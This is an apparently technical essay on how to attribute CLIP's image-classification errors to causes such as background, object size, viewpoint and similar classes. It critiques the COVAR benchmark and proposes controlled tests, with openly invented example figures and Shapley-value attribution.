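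*Zero123++* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a toy cat among its examples because the cat's back is so uncertain. It also found that parts of an object not visible in the input image come out much worse unless the model receives a summary of the whole image. *One-2-3-45* (2023) tested the earlier Zero123 against true renderings and found that its views were more accurate when the camera moved only a little. The error therefore grows with the angle that the test is meant to vary. *MVG4D* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of generation, still lists inconsistent structure and texture among the drawbacks of such methods.

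When *Zero123++* generates a new view of an object, the camera height, the object's size and the background can change along with the side that faces the viewer. According to SUDO-AI-3D's project page, the model draws a plain grey background by default. Its newest version also gives every object a standard size, whatever its size in the input. In the version that Shi and colleagues describe, the camera is either 30 degrees above the object or 20 degrees below it.

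Agarwal and colleagues don't describe how they kept or restored the scenery. If they used the default output, the fall from 52.2% to 26.1% includes the effect of replacing the scene with grey. The background-driven errors would also need a different interpretation, because the images would contain no railway track or beach to suggest a label. Anyone who uses COVAR can check this by opening a few of the viewpoint images.

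An investigator can use objects filmed from all sides to check whether Zero123++ preserves the object when it generates a new view. They give Zero123++ one frame and have it generate a view for which a real frame exists. They then run CLIP on the original frame, the real new view and the generated one, with the object cut out and placed on the same grey background at the same size in each. Like the placebo edit, the real new view serves as a control. It separates the drop caused by the change in viewpoint from the drop caused by errors in the generated image.

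Suppose accuracy is 75% on the original frames, 65% on the real new views and 45% on the generated ones. The new angle then lowers accuracy by 10 points, and faults in the generated images lower it by another 20. The investigator should report these figures separately for views at 30, 90 and 150 degrees to either side, since the faults probably grow with the angle.

COVAR's objects have no real frames from other angles, so people have to judge the generated views. Volunteers can name the object in each view, and an investigator can discard the views they get wrong. People in Ollikka and colleagues' experiment named nearly all the turned objects, so if many volunteers fail here, the generator is a likely cause. People's high ratings of COVAR's edited backgrounds don't show whether the generated views are accurate, because those ratings concern Emu2's edits.

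### How much of the object is left

Agarwal and colleagues interpret the scale result as a sign that CLIP relies more on the background when objects are small. In one of their examples, CLIP correctly labels an African elephant on a railway track at its original size. After outpainting, CLIP predicts "freight car", and the evidence for its prediction moves to the background.

Outpainting makes the elephant smaller in CLIP's input. If it makes the canvas *f* times as wide and as high, the original picture covers 1/*f*² of the canvas. CLIP ViT-B/16 shrinks the whole canvas to 224 by 224 pixels, which it divides into 196 patches.

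| Canvas width, relative to the original | Width of the original picture (pixels) | Patches it covers | Patches covered by an object that fills half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 196 | 98 |
| 2 | 112 | 49 | 24.5 |
| 4 | 56 | 12.3 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 28 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

At the largest expansion, the entire original photograph occupies 28 by 28 pixels, an area of about three patches, and the object may cover only one or two. If the picture is exactly in the middle of the canvas, it lies across the corners of four patches, and the new scenery fills about a quarter of each. (This takes "8 times" to mean the width. If it meant the area, the picture would be 79 pixels wide and would cover about 24 patches.)

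With so little evidence about the elephant left, even a model that prefers objects to backgrounds would have to rely on the railway track. A person who saw the picture at that size might also guess a train. By the definition of background reliance, the label depends more on the background here. But that can happen either because CLIP ignores usable evidence about the elephant or because there is hardly any, and these two problems need different fixes.

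Shrinking the object lowers accuracy on every class, including zebras, which CLIP recognized well on almost any background. This uniform drop suggests that lost information explains much of the result. New backgrounds hardly affected some classes but lowered accuracy by more than 50 points on others, as one would expect if only some classes depend on their surroundings.

The 33.9% is hard to interpret for three reasons. It pools four scales, so the share could be modest at the smallest expansion and very high at the largest. CCI, the method that makes the maps, divides the patches into seven clusters, and an object that covers only two or three patches may be grouped with scenery. The outpainting may also have added objects that are on the label list. If Stable Diffusion extended the railway track and drew a freight car on it, "freight car" would correctly describe part of the image.

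### Controls for small objects

CLIP may mislabel a small object because shrinking it loses information or because the background overrides it. Three controls can distinguish these causes. Each starts with a photograph in which CLIP labels the object correctly at full size but incorrectly when it is small.

In the blank-background control, the investigator keeps the small object at the same size and position but replaces everything else with plain grey. If CLIP now gives the right label, the object contained enough information to identify it, and the original background caused the error.

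The zoom control uses the image after CLIP's preprocessing has reduced it to 224 pixels. The investigator crops the small object and enlarges it to fill the frame. The result is blurred because enlarging doesn't restore lost detail. If CLIP recognizes the blurred object, the few remaining pixels contained enough information to identify it. A second crop, taken from the original file, shows whether CLIP can recognize the object when its details are intact.

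The third control keeps the small object in its scene and uses a version of the model that takes larger images. This gives the object more patches without changing how much of the frame it fills.

Testing both the blank and enlarged versions distinguishes three possible explanations for the same accuracy in the original test. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Version of the image | Detail is lost | Object covers too few patches | Background overrides the object |
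|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, in the scene | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Full size, on grey | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Small, in the scene | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Small, on grey | 20% | 20% | 55% |
| Small, then enlarged with its blur | 25% | 60% | 60% |

If the image has lost the detail needed to identify the object, neither enlarging the object nor removing the background helps. If the object covers too few patches, enlarging it helps but removing the background doesn't. If the background causes the error, both help. Enlarging the object can't distinguish the last two explanations alone, because it also pushes the background out of the frame. The same ambiguity arises in ObjectNet, where classifying objects from their bounding boxes both removed clutter and made the objects larger.

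The table needs the row for full-size objects on grey because blanking the background can itself lower accuracy. In *LAS-CLIP* (2026), plain CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 66.5% on ImageNet-S, the version of ImageNet with object outlines. MaskAdaptedCLIP, which the paper groups with techniques that modify the pixels, scored 57.9%. LAS-CLIP, which steers the model's attention towards the object without changing the pixels, scored 69.9%. So when CLIP fails on a small object on grey, the grey may be the cause. Comparing the drop from full size to small in the scene (45 points in every column) with the same drop on grey (42, 42 and 7 points) largely removes this problem. Another control is to block attention to the background patches, as CCI does, which adds no grey.

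How low a resolution CLIP can tolerate depends on the labels it has to choose between. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) had CLIP sort photographs into male and female at reduced resolutions. Halving the resolution made little difference. CLIP was especially poor at recognizing women from the area around the eyes, but it did better on women's whole faces at a quarter of the resolution than on their eye areas at full resolution. The paper concludes that resolution alone can't explain the failure. COVAR's task is much harder, with pictures as small as an eighth of their original width and 1,000 names to choose from, so its objects need their own zoom test.

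Agarwal and colleagues tested three models at two input sizes each, so COVAR's results include a rough version of the resolution control. The table shows accuracy and background-driven errors at reduced scale, along with the number of patches the original picture would cover on the largest canvas.

| Model | Input width (pixels) | Patches for the original picture | Accuracy | Background-driven, share of images |
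|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 224 | 4 | 28.3% | 21.6% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 336 | 9 | 31.8% | 19.4% |
| ViT-H, DFN-5B | 224 | 4 | 38.2% | 18.2% |
| ViT-H, DFN-5B | 378 | 11 | 39.3% | 18.5% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 384 | 9 | 37.8% | 22.9% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 512 | 16 | 36.4% | 25.0% |

Doubling the number of patches improves OpenAI's model by 3.5 points and makes SigLIP 2 slightly worse. This may not be evidence against the idea that models fail on small objects because the objects cover too few patches. Larger inputs help only if the image file contains the extra detail, and the paper doesn't give the size of the outpainted files. If they are 512 pixels wide, the original picture is 64 pixels wide on the largest canvas and has lost most of its detail before any model receives it.

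The evidence on patch size is similarly suggestive and equally uncertain. At reduced scale, the background-driven share is 50.7% for a model trained on DataComp-1B with 32-pixel patches and 30.5% for one trained on the same data with 16-pixel patches. Agarwal and colleagues infer that finer patches reduce reliance on the background. But on the largest canvas, the 32-pixel model has exactly one patch for the whole original picture, so it may just get less detail about the object.

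*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* tried to make CLIP recognise overlooked objects by changing its attention. In the final layer, the CLS token gives part of its attention to itself, and the researchers set that part to zero so that more went to the patches. In photographs of household objects on or beside furniture, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on off-centre objects from 31.9% to 49.2%, so the patches evidently held information that the CLS token wasn't collecting. On the tiny pictures in the outer cells of the grid, accuracy stayed at 15.7%. Either those patches held little useful information, or the change didn't send enough attention to the right ones. Enlarging the same pictures to fill the frame would show which explanation is correct.

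## Testing for confusion between similar classes

CLIP may label a chimpanzee a siamang even when the animal fills the frame and faces the camera against a plain background. Both are apes with black fur, long arms and dark faces. Investigators can test for this kind of error by keeping the photograph the same and changing the list of names or the scoring method, which takes less work than editing images. But confusing two animals that look alike doesn't prove that the resemblance caused the error.

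### Why similar classes leave a small margin

In the margin formula, *z*·(*t* − *r*), the embeddings of the image and the two names all have length one. The margin therefore can't be larger than the distance between the names:

margin ≤ length of (*t* − *r*) = √(2 − 2 cos(*t*, *r*))

If the cosine similarity is 0.6 between "chimpanzee" and "teapot" and 0.9 between "chimpanzee" and "siamang", the margin over "teapot" can be at most 0.89 and the margin over "siamang" at most 0.45. Real margins are far smaller, but the margin over "siamang" is still half the margin over "teapot" if the image embedding makes the same angle with both differences between text embeddings. A photograph of a chimpanzee also fits both ape names fairly well, which reduces the margin over "siamang" further.

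A short distance between two class names also limits how much the background can contribute to telling them apart. A forest background probably does little to help CLIP distinguish two apes that both live in forests. Jaguars and cheetahs also look alike, but captions probably place them in different scenery, so the background may distinguish them better than the animal's appearance does.

### Checking the label first

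The investigator should first confirm that CLIP was wrong. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a leading ImageNet model made on a set of 20,000 images. A panel of five compared the predictions with the pictures and with other examples of each class. In one case, the panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and confirmed that a plain yellow car was a taxi, as the model had predicted. For 298 images (44%), the panel judged the prediction correct or unclear, or found a problem with the original label.

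That percentage would probably be lower for zero-shot CLIP, which makes many more real mistakes. But labels for similar classes are especially suspect because people confuse those classes too. Vasudevan and colleagues cite an estimate by bird experts that at least 4% of ImageNet's bird images have the wrong label.

Some labels are incomplete rather than wrong. ImageNet gives each picture one label, even if the picture shows an ox, a barn and a fence. Some classes also overlap, such as "tusker", meaning any animal with tusks, and "African elephant". *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that first removes apparent errors caused by either problem, then sorts the rest into types. It accepts "tusker" for a picture labelled "African elephant" but not the reverse, since a tusker could be a boar. For some models, missing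 labels for other objects in the picture accounted for up to 60% of the apparent errors.

### Ranking, merging and removing names

If the label really is wrong, the next step is to list the names that scored higher than the true one. Whether all of them name classes similar to the true one matters more than the true name's rank. For a photo of a chimpanzee, ranking "chimpanzee" second, behind "siamang", fits the pattern of fine-grained confusion, and so does ranking it fourth, behind "siamang", "gibbon" and "gorilla". If "croquet ball" also scored higher, similarity between apes can't be the whole explanation.

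Scoring by broader categories applies the same idea to a whole dataset. Investigators sort similar-looking classes into groups before running CLIP, then count a label as right if it falls in the same group as the true class. Peychev and colleagues made 161 such groups for ImageNet by asking which classes an untrained person could reasonably confuse. The groups contain 6.7 classes on average and 31 at most, and 74 classes belong to no group. A wrong label picked at random would fall in the right group about 0.6% of the time for a group of average size and 3% of the time for the largest, so chance explains very little of any rise in accuracy after grouping.

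The groups should reflect appearance as well as meaning. Vasudevan and colleagues measured how far apart classes were in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree by meaning. "Goblet" and "vase" are four steps apart, but the panel judged a mistake between them to be fine-grained. The investigator should also keep the original prompts and merge the answers afterwards, because replacing "chimpanzee" with "ape" would test a different text embedding.

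Merging similar classes can also help interpret a background test. If new backgrounds lower accuracy by 20 points with the original classes but by only 5 with the merged ones, most of the extra errors are confusions between similar classes. The new backgrounds still caused these errors, but only where CLIP's scores for the similar classes were already close.

The investigator can also remove rivals from the list. Removing only the winning name corrects the label exactly when the true name ranked second, so it adds nothing to the ranking. Removing the whole group of look-alikes is more useful because it reveals the margin over the nearest dissimilar name. In this invented example, CLIP gets both chimpanzees wrong by the same amount:

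| Similarity to | Clear photograph | Unclear photograph |
|---|---|---|
| "siamang" | 0.290 | 0.252 |
| "chimpanzee" | 0.286 | 0.248 |
| "croquet ball" (nearest dissimilar name) | 0.245 | 0.246 |
| Margin with all names | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| Margin without the look-alikes | +0.041 | +0.002 |

In the clear photograph, the animal is easy to recognize as an ape, and only the species is wrong. In the unclear one, "chimpanzee" scores barely higher than "croquet ball" even after "siamang" is removed. Something else has probably weakened the evidence, such as a small object, an odd pose or a misleading background, and the investigator should return to the tests for those causes.

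### Adding a distinguishing description

The last test adds a description to each class name, such as "a chimpanzee, an ape with large ears" and "a siamang, a black gibbon with a throat pouch". If this corrects the label, the image embedding contained enough information to separate the two apes, but classification with the plain names didn't use it. As a control, the investigator can add a description that fits both, such as "an ape with black fur". If that corrects just as many labels, the improvement comes from the change of wording rather than the distinguishing detail.

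A description that fails to correct the label is much weaker evidence, because CLIP responds weakly to details in a prompt. Xue, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, found that CLIP's average accuracy was 78.24% with class names alone and 24.31% with descriptions alone. Replacing the right name with a wrong one lowered the image-prompt similarity score by an average of 5.91, where matching prompts scored between about 19 and 27. Replacing a matching description with a mismatched one lowered it by only 0.23. For pets, aircraft and flowers, whose classes are often hard to tell apart, this swap changed the score by 0.1 or less, and for flowers the mismatched descriptions scored slightly higher.

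Xue and colleagues found that CLIP matched descriptions of details better when given random crops of the image. A failed test is therefore worth repeating on a crop of the ape's head. If CLIP then chooses the right label, the investigator should also run the plain names on the same crop, since cropping enlarges the head and removes most of the background, and either change could correct the label without the descriptions.

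### How Agarwal and colleagues count similar-class errors

Running all these tests on thousands of errors would take a long time, so Agarwal and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, the true and predicted class names. They asked whether a person would easily confuse the two in a standard image, considering shape, colour and texture, and allowed only the answers "similar" and "different". For example, "siamang" and "chimpanzee" are similar, while "lion" and "bicycle" are different. They did this only for foreground-driven errors, those whose heat map mainly overlapped the foreground mask.

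By this method, similar-class errors make up 46.6% of CLIP ViT-B/16's errors on ImageNet and 60.4% on CounterAnimal. (CLIP's error rate on CounterAnimal's hard group is also 46.6%, by coincidence.) Agarwal and colleagues conclude that confusion between similar classes is a much larger source of error than the background.

GPT-4o doesn't see the photograph, so it judges only whether the two classes are similar in general. If a distant chimpanzee covers only two patches, CLIP may choose "siamang" because the details of the face are lost. This counts as a similar-class error even though enlarging the animal would correct the label. The 46.6% is therefore better read as the share of errors in which CLIP chose a class similar to the correct one than as the share caused by similarity.

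The rule that only foreground-driven errors are eligible also hides overlaps between causes, because each error is counted under only one. Suppose CLIP labels a jaguar on grassland "cheetah". If most of the heat falls on the grass, the error counts as background-driven, and GPT-4o isn't used to check whether the two cats look alike. If most of it falls on the jaguar, the error counts as similar-class, even if a different background would correct it.

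Background-driven errors are 9.1% of the total on ImageNet, and any number of them could also be confusions between similar classes. The full share of errors that confuse similar classes is therefore between 46.6% and 55.7% on ImageNet, and between 60.4% and 67.1% on CounterAnimal. Asking GPT-4o about every error would give the exact shares. The published figures don't narrow down how many similar-class errors the background helped cause, which could be anywhere from none to all of them.

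### Earlier audits of ImageNet errors

Errors had been sorted in this way before Agarwal and colleagues did it. Once the panel had set aside faulty labels, Vasudevan and colleagues divided the remaining 378 mistakes into four types: fine-grained errors; spurious correlations; "out-of-vocabulary" errors, in which the picture shows something with no ImageNet class of its own and the model names a similar class; and "non-prototypical" errors, in which the object is an unusual example of its class. Peychev and colleagues later automated this sorting and compared 962 models.

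The table converts the results to shares of errors. "Everything else" is what remains after subtracting the first two columns from 100%.

| Audit | Model | Similar class | Spurious or background | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudevan and colleagues | ViT-3B, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 64.0% | 13.8% | 22.2% |
| Peychev and colleagues | The same model and errors | 59.3% | 8.2% | 32.5% |
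| Agarwal and colleagues | Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 | 46.6% | 9.1% | 44.3% |

All three methods find far more similar-class errors than spurious ones, but the spurious counts in the middle column are less reliable. The panel attributed 52 errors to spurious correlations and the program 31, but they agreed on only seven. The program marks an error as spurious if the predicted class and a class actually in the image appear together in at least two other images. This rule can catch the error when a photo of a person in a ski mask in the Alps is mislabeled "ski". It is less able to catch errors caused by grass or sky, which aren't ImageNet classes. Agreement was much higher on fine-grained errors, where the program also classified 192 of the panel's 242 as fine-grained.

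The order of the checks also affects how an error is classified. Peychev and colleagues look for a similar class before a spurious correlation, while Agarwal and colleagues look for the background first. If CLIP labels a jaguar "cheetah" because of the grass, and the heat map highlights the grass, the first procedure would count the error as confusion between similar classes and the second would count it as a background error. The panel's definition of a spurious correlation is also broader than background reliance. In one of its examples, the model predicted "desktop computer" for a desk with a mouse and a monitor but no computer.

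In *ImageNet-X*, annotators compared each picture with three typical pictures of the same class and marked which of sixteen factors set it apart, including pose, occlusion, style and whether it showed a distinct breed or type. These annotations don't record any model's answer, so they can show that a chimpanzee was partly hidden but not that CLIP labelled it a siamang.

### The errors left over

Errors that are neither background-driven nor similar-class get less attention than either, although there are a lot of them. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on COVAR, they make up about 41% of errors with varied backgrounds and 52% with new viewpoints. On the images with varied backgrounds, they also account for most of the difference between weaker and stronger models. These are shares of images, calculated from the published accuracies and error shares:

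| Model | Right | Background-driven | Similar class | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 7.3% | 19.4% | 25.4% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 7.5% | 20.9% | 19.5% |
| ViT-H, DFN-5B, 378 pixels | 65.2% | 5.5% | 18.9% | 10.3% |

The ViT-H is 17.3 points more accurate than the ViT-B/32, and about 15 of those points come from the last column. Similar-class errors hardly change. The models differ in size, training data and input resolution, so the comparison can't show which differences helped. The result fits the finding by Peychev and colleagues that the errors their program can't explain become a smaller share of all errors as models improve.

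In some of the remaining errors, CLIP named another object in the picture, as when it named the bucket instead of the polar bear. To measure CLIP's bias towards prominent objects, *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* tested the model on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes that usually contain several objects. CLIP scored 36.9% in mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures that contain a category above those that don't. An ordinary network trained on the dataset scored 78.5%. On ImageNet, CLIP's answer counts as wrong if it names a more prominent object than the one the label refers to. COVAR's backgrounds include a crowded marketplace and a living room, so Emu2 may have added such objects itself.

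GPT-4o can also miss a resemblance that is obvious in the photograph. In one of the panel's examples, a classifier answered "hamster" for an image that ImageNet labels "syringe". The image showed a chinchilla, which looks like a hamster but isn't an ImageNet class. Someone comparing only the two names would miss that the classifier had nearly identified the animal. Such out-of-vocabulary errors made up 14.3% of the panel's total. Peychev and colleagues show a similar problem with an unusually shaped whistle that a model labelled "perfume".

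Unfamiliar viewpoints probably produce many cases like the whistle, which may partly explain why the share rises to 52% with new viewpoints. Faults in the generated views, background effects that the heat map misses, and any faulty ImageNet labels would also raise the share.

An investigator can estimate how much each of these contributes by inspecting a random sample of, say, 200 remaining errors. For each one, they should check whether the picture contains an object of the predicted class, and whether the labelled object resembles that class in this view. If neither is true, they should look at the class name and any writing in the picture.

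### Ambiguous names and text in pictures

ImageNet has one class called "crane" for the bird and another for the machine. If both prompts are "a photo of a crane", their text embeddings are identical, so the margin between them is zero for every photograph. The order of the class list then determines which of the two labels is chosen. Counting this error as fine-grained confusion would be misleading, because the bird and the machine look nothing alike and no change to the picture could fix it.

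*From What to How* found failure cases by flagging components that contributed far more to an image's score for a wrong class than they usually did for images that belonged to that class. The researchers then inspected the flagged components by hand and counted 76 cases of ambiguous words, 78 of compound nouns, 21 of text in images and 57 of spurious correlations. These are counts of distinct problems, not wrong labels, so they don't show that language causes more errors than backgrounds do.

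Compound class names can cause errors when a picture matches only part of the name. For example, a lake can match the "water" in "waterbird", and a picture of something else Egyptian might score highly for "Egyptian cat". Text in a picture can also match a class name even if the object doesn't.

Changing the class name can separate these problems from spurious correlations. *From What to How* compared short class names with ImageNet's full ones, which often add synonyms or a scientific name. The full names raised CLIP's AUROC for separating real members of a class from misleading images by 0.135 for ambiguous words and 0.060 for compound nouns, but changed it by only −0.001 for spurious correlations. So if a fuller name corrects an error, the short name probably caused it. This is consistent with the weak effect of descriptions that Xue and colleagues found, because a synonym can change which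 object the prompt refers to, while a description such as "a red beak" only adds a detail.

The most direct way to test whether text in a picture affects CLIP's label is to cover the text and run CLIP again. Covering an equally large area without text shows whether the patch itself changes the label.

### Exchanging the animals' habitats

When two animals look alike but live in different habitats, their resemblance and the background can together cause an error. To test for this, the investigator pastes several jaguars and several cheetahs into both forest and savanna scenes, so that every picture is edited in the same way. For each picture, the investigator records the label CLIP assigns and its similarity score for "jaguar" minus its score for "cheetah".

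The same test with a dissimilar pair provides a comparison. In these invented results, the second column of numbers comes from repeating the procedure with zebras in place of cheetahs:

| Picture | "Jaguar" minus "cheetah" | "Jaguar" minus "zebra" |
|---|---|---|
| Jaguar in forest | +0.013 | +0.058 |
| Jaguar on savanna | −0.003 | +0.042 |
| Other animal in forest | +0.003 | −0.042 |
| Other animal on savanna | −0.013 | −0.058 |

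A positive score means that CLIP chooses the label "jaguar". Moving any animal from savanna to forest raises the score by 0.016. Replacing a cheetah with a jaguar in the same scene raises it by only 0.010, so the habitat determines which of the two cats CLIP chooses. Replacing a zebra with a jaguar raises it by 0.100, so the animal determines the label, even though the background has the same effect on the score. CLIP labels every animal correctly in its usual habitat, so a test on ordinary photographs could miss the problem.

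These differences are more informative than the labels alone. If CLIP labels all four pictures of cats "cheetah", it may be biased towards that name, perhaps because of the prompt. A constant bias adds the same amount to every picture's score, so it cancels out when the investigator subtracts one picture's score from another's. With the full list of names, CLIP might also give both cats a third label, such as "leopard", so the investigator should record the highest-scoring name as well as the two scores.

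COVAR is poorly suited to this test, even though it puts every object on the same 20 backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues chose its 33 classes to be diverse and avoided many breeds or species of the same kind. For example, it includes chimpanzees but not siamangs, and it has no jaguars or cheetahs. An investigator would have to make new pictures, starting with the pairs of classes that CLIP confuses most often and whose usual surroundings differ.

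## Combining the tests to assign errors to causes

In the habitat exchange, two causes together produce one error. This probably happens often in real photographs, so an investigator diagnosing a model's failures should run every test on every error, even after one test has restored the right label.

### A procedure for a sample of errors

The investigator draws wrong labels at random from the photographs of interest and takes each one through six steps:

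1. Check that the model was wrong. Set aside photographs with faulty or incomplete labels, and keep a count of them.
2. Swap the background. Paste the object, at the same size and position, onto five scenes chosen in advance.
3. Enlarge the object within its original scene, and use the zoom control to see whether its pixels still hold enough detail.
4. Change the view, if another photograph or a 3D model of the object exists. Often neither does, and the record should then read "not tested" instead of "no repair".
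5. Remove the names of similar classes from the list.
6. Run attribution on the original photograph, both for the wrong name and for the difference between the wrong name and the true one.

The five scenes should suit neither the true class nor the predicted one. A scene that suits the true class can correct an error that the original background did not contribute to. For example, if the object contributes −0.005 to the margin and the original background contributes zero, such a scene could add 0.01 and restore the right label.

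When counting repairs, requiring a majority of the new scenes to restore the correct label is much safer than accepting any success. If each new scene had an independent 10% chance of restoring the label by accident, at least one of five scenes would do so for 41% of errors, and at least one of 20 for 88%. At least three of five would do so for only about 1%. A placebo edit is still necessary because every image in a sample of errors starts out misclassified, so even a random change in correctness looks like a repair.

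The record should list every change that restores the correct label. In these invented results for 200 errors, each change is tried alone, then in pairs if no single change works. The table leaves out viewpoint.

| What restores the right label | Errors |
|---|---|
| New background only | 12 |
| New background, or a larger object | 10 |
| New background, or removing similar names | 8 |
| Larger object only | 28 |
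| Larger object, or removing similar names | 12 |
| Removing similar names only | 70 |
| Two changes together, but neither alone | 20 |
| Nothing tried | 40 |

Replacing the background corrects 30 errors, or 15%. Enlarging the object corrects 25%, and removing similar names corrects 45%. An investigator who assigned each error to one cause would attribute 15% to the background if they checked it first but 6% if they checked it last, even with the same photographs and model.

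*ImageNet-X* defines factors that can be used to describe each photograph alongside its repairs, such as "smaller" for an object that occupies only a small part of the scene. Its pose factor needs splitting because it also covers objects that are just in a different part of the frame.

### When the heat map and the swap disagree

Attribution and background swaps can give four combinations of results. The "swap" column records whether neutral scenes restored the right label.

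| Main evidence for the wrong label | Swap | What it suggests | Test that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Repairs it | The background caused the error | Placebo edit |
| Background | Doesn't | The object's own evidence is also weak | Enlarge the object, then change the view |
| Object | Repairs it | The background decided between two plausible names | Map of the difference between the names, and a placebo edit |
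| Object | Doesn't | Similar classes, an odd view or a problem with the name | Remove similar names, then change the view |

A pair of images from Agarwal and colleagues nearly matches the top row. CLIP labels a barn spider correctly on one background but labels it a crab when the background is a beach, and the heatmap highlights the beach. Moving the spider to a second beach would show whether beaches cause the error or only something in that picture does.

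When the heat map highlights the background but swapping the background doesn't restore the correct label, the investigator should check whether the wrong label changed. Suppose CLIP labels a tiny elephant on a railway track a "freight car", then labels it a "boulder" on a neutral hillside. The track determined which wrong label CLIP gave, but CLIP would have been wrong anyway. Counting only restored labels would miss the track's effect, while relying only on the heat map would exaggerate its importance. The replacement scene can also make recognition harder. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) found that people recognized small objects slightly less well in scenes that violated gravity than with no scene at all.

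Examining each patch separately makes it easier to judge whether the model had enough evidence about the object. *How Far Is Too Far?* did this for a vision transformer trained as an ordinary classifier, using 75,000 pasted images. In some errors, many patches pointed to the right class when decoded individually, but the final answer was wrong. The paper calls these errors "found-but-lost". The right class was among the model's top five guesses in 98.7% of them, usually in second place, compared with 37% of errors where few patches pointed to it. So if the true name ranks 40th and the patches don't match it either, a new background probably won't help. CLIP's patches may behave differently, and the paper doesn't establish what causes the found-but-lost errors.

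The jaguar labelled "cheetah" belongs in the third row if the heat map highlights the animal but swapping in a neutral background corrects the label. In this case, the swap should count for more than the map because it directly tests whether the background caused the error. This holds only if the swap corrects many more errors than the placebo does.

The last row is the least specific. In another of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, CLIP labels an upside-down trailer truck a "moving van", and the heat map is concentrated on the vehicle. Removing "moving van" and similar names from the candidate labels might correct the error, but turning the picture the right way up might also correct it. The investigator should try both and record both results.

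### Why the order of the changes matters

Suppose an investigator photographs the same objects under four conditions and gets these invented accuracies:

| | Large object | Small object |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar background | 80% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar background | 70% | 25% |

Accuracy falls 55 points from the best condition to the worst. If the investigator changes the background first, accuracy falls 10 points, and shrinking the object then lowers it by another 45. If the investigator shrinks the object first, accuracy falls 20 points, and changing the background then lowers it by another 35. Both accounts are correct because the effect of the background depends on the size of the object.

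This dependence is called an interaction. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of language models that write code, measures it as the actual result minus the result that the separate effects predict. Here the separate effects are 10 and 20 points, so

interaction = 25 − (80 − 10 − 20) = −25 points

The negative sign means that changing both the background and the object's size lowers accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate drops. Some interaction in accuracy is expected even if the two effects on the margin just add up, because a small object, like the jaguar on the grass, has a small margin, so a background change can more easily change its label. Recording margins as well as labels shows whether the background's effect on the margin also grows as the object shrinks.

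An audit of errors starts from the worst condition, where the background is unfamiliar and the object is small. Changing to a familiar background would gain 35 points and enlarging the object would gain 45. These gains add up to 80 points, although the total loss is only 55. A study that starts with good photographs and worsens one factor at a time would find losses that add up to only 30 points. The same model can therefore appear to have a small background problem in one study and a large one in another.

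There is good evidence that background and size interact in real photographs. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) greyed out everything around an object and had models search about 845,000 other objects for one of the same kind, comparing only the features inside the object's outline. SigLIP 2 kept 84% of its full-photograph accuracy for the largest third of objects, but only 18% for the smallest third. For EVA-02-CLIP, a different CLIP model, the figures were 81% and 15%.

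This test measures search rather than labelling by name, and small objects in ordinary photographs may also be blurred or half hidden. The grey itself also has an effect. When a search failed, the object's features had moved closer to those of objects on plain backgrounds. But the difference between large and small objects is big enough that it is unsafe to give a single figure for how much the background hurts performance without saying how big the objects were.

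People depend on context in a similar way. In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019), participants recognized very small objects 4.7 times as well with the full scene as with a tight box around the object, but large objects only 1.1 times as well.

Other combinations of factors can lower accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects. In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) placed 3D models in photographed scenes and trained a simple classifier on CLIP's embeddings of the resulting images. Accuracy started at 72.2%. Changing one factor at a time lowered it by 42.4 points for pose, 25.4 for background, 19.8 for size, 5.7 for position and 2.7 for the colour of the light. These drops add up to 96 points, which is more than the starting accuracy, so they must overlap when all the factors change at once.

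Measuring the interaction between background and object size requires all four cells of the table. COVAR reports only three: about 76% for the original photographs, 52.2% with new backgrounds, and 25.0% with new backgrounds and smaller objects. The cell for small objects on familiar backgrounds is missing because Agarwal and colleagues made the smaller versions from images whose backgrounds they had already changed. An analyst could fill the gap by taking the edited images whose new background happens to be familiar and comparing them at both sizes.

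*SI-Score* (2021) provides a design for new test images. Its rotation set combines four object sizes with 18 angles, giving 72 versions of each object on each background. An investigator who pastes objects onto backgrounds can similarly combine two sizes with several familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

### Sharing out the loss with Shapley values

If a report needs one number per cause, the Shapley value is a reasonable choice. It comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. The calculation takes every order in which the factors could change, notes what each factor costs when its turn comes, and averages the costs:

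background = (10 + 35) / 2 = 22.5 points

scale = (20 + 45) / 2 = 32.5 points

The two values always add up to the total loss, here 55 points, and neither depends on which change the investigator made first.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to models that lose accuracy when they move to new data. One model, trained on data from the Midwest to predict deaths in intensive care, did worse in hospitals in the southern United States. The method assigned 29.5% of the drop to a difference in patients' ages, much of which the researchers had created on purpose. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the drop by 36.6%. In this one case, the Shapley share was a fair guide to how much the repair would help.

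Zhang and colleagues had to estimate the intermediate conditions by reweighting their existing data, and they assumed that they knew how the variables caused one another. Someone who edits images can create most of the conditions directly, but the number of conditions doubles with each factor, so four factors (background, scale, view and the list of names) require 16. If a generated view has faults, the errors they cause would be counted as viewpoint errors.

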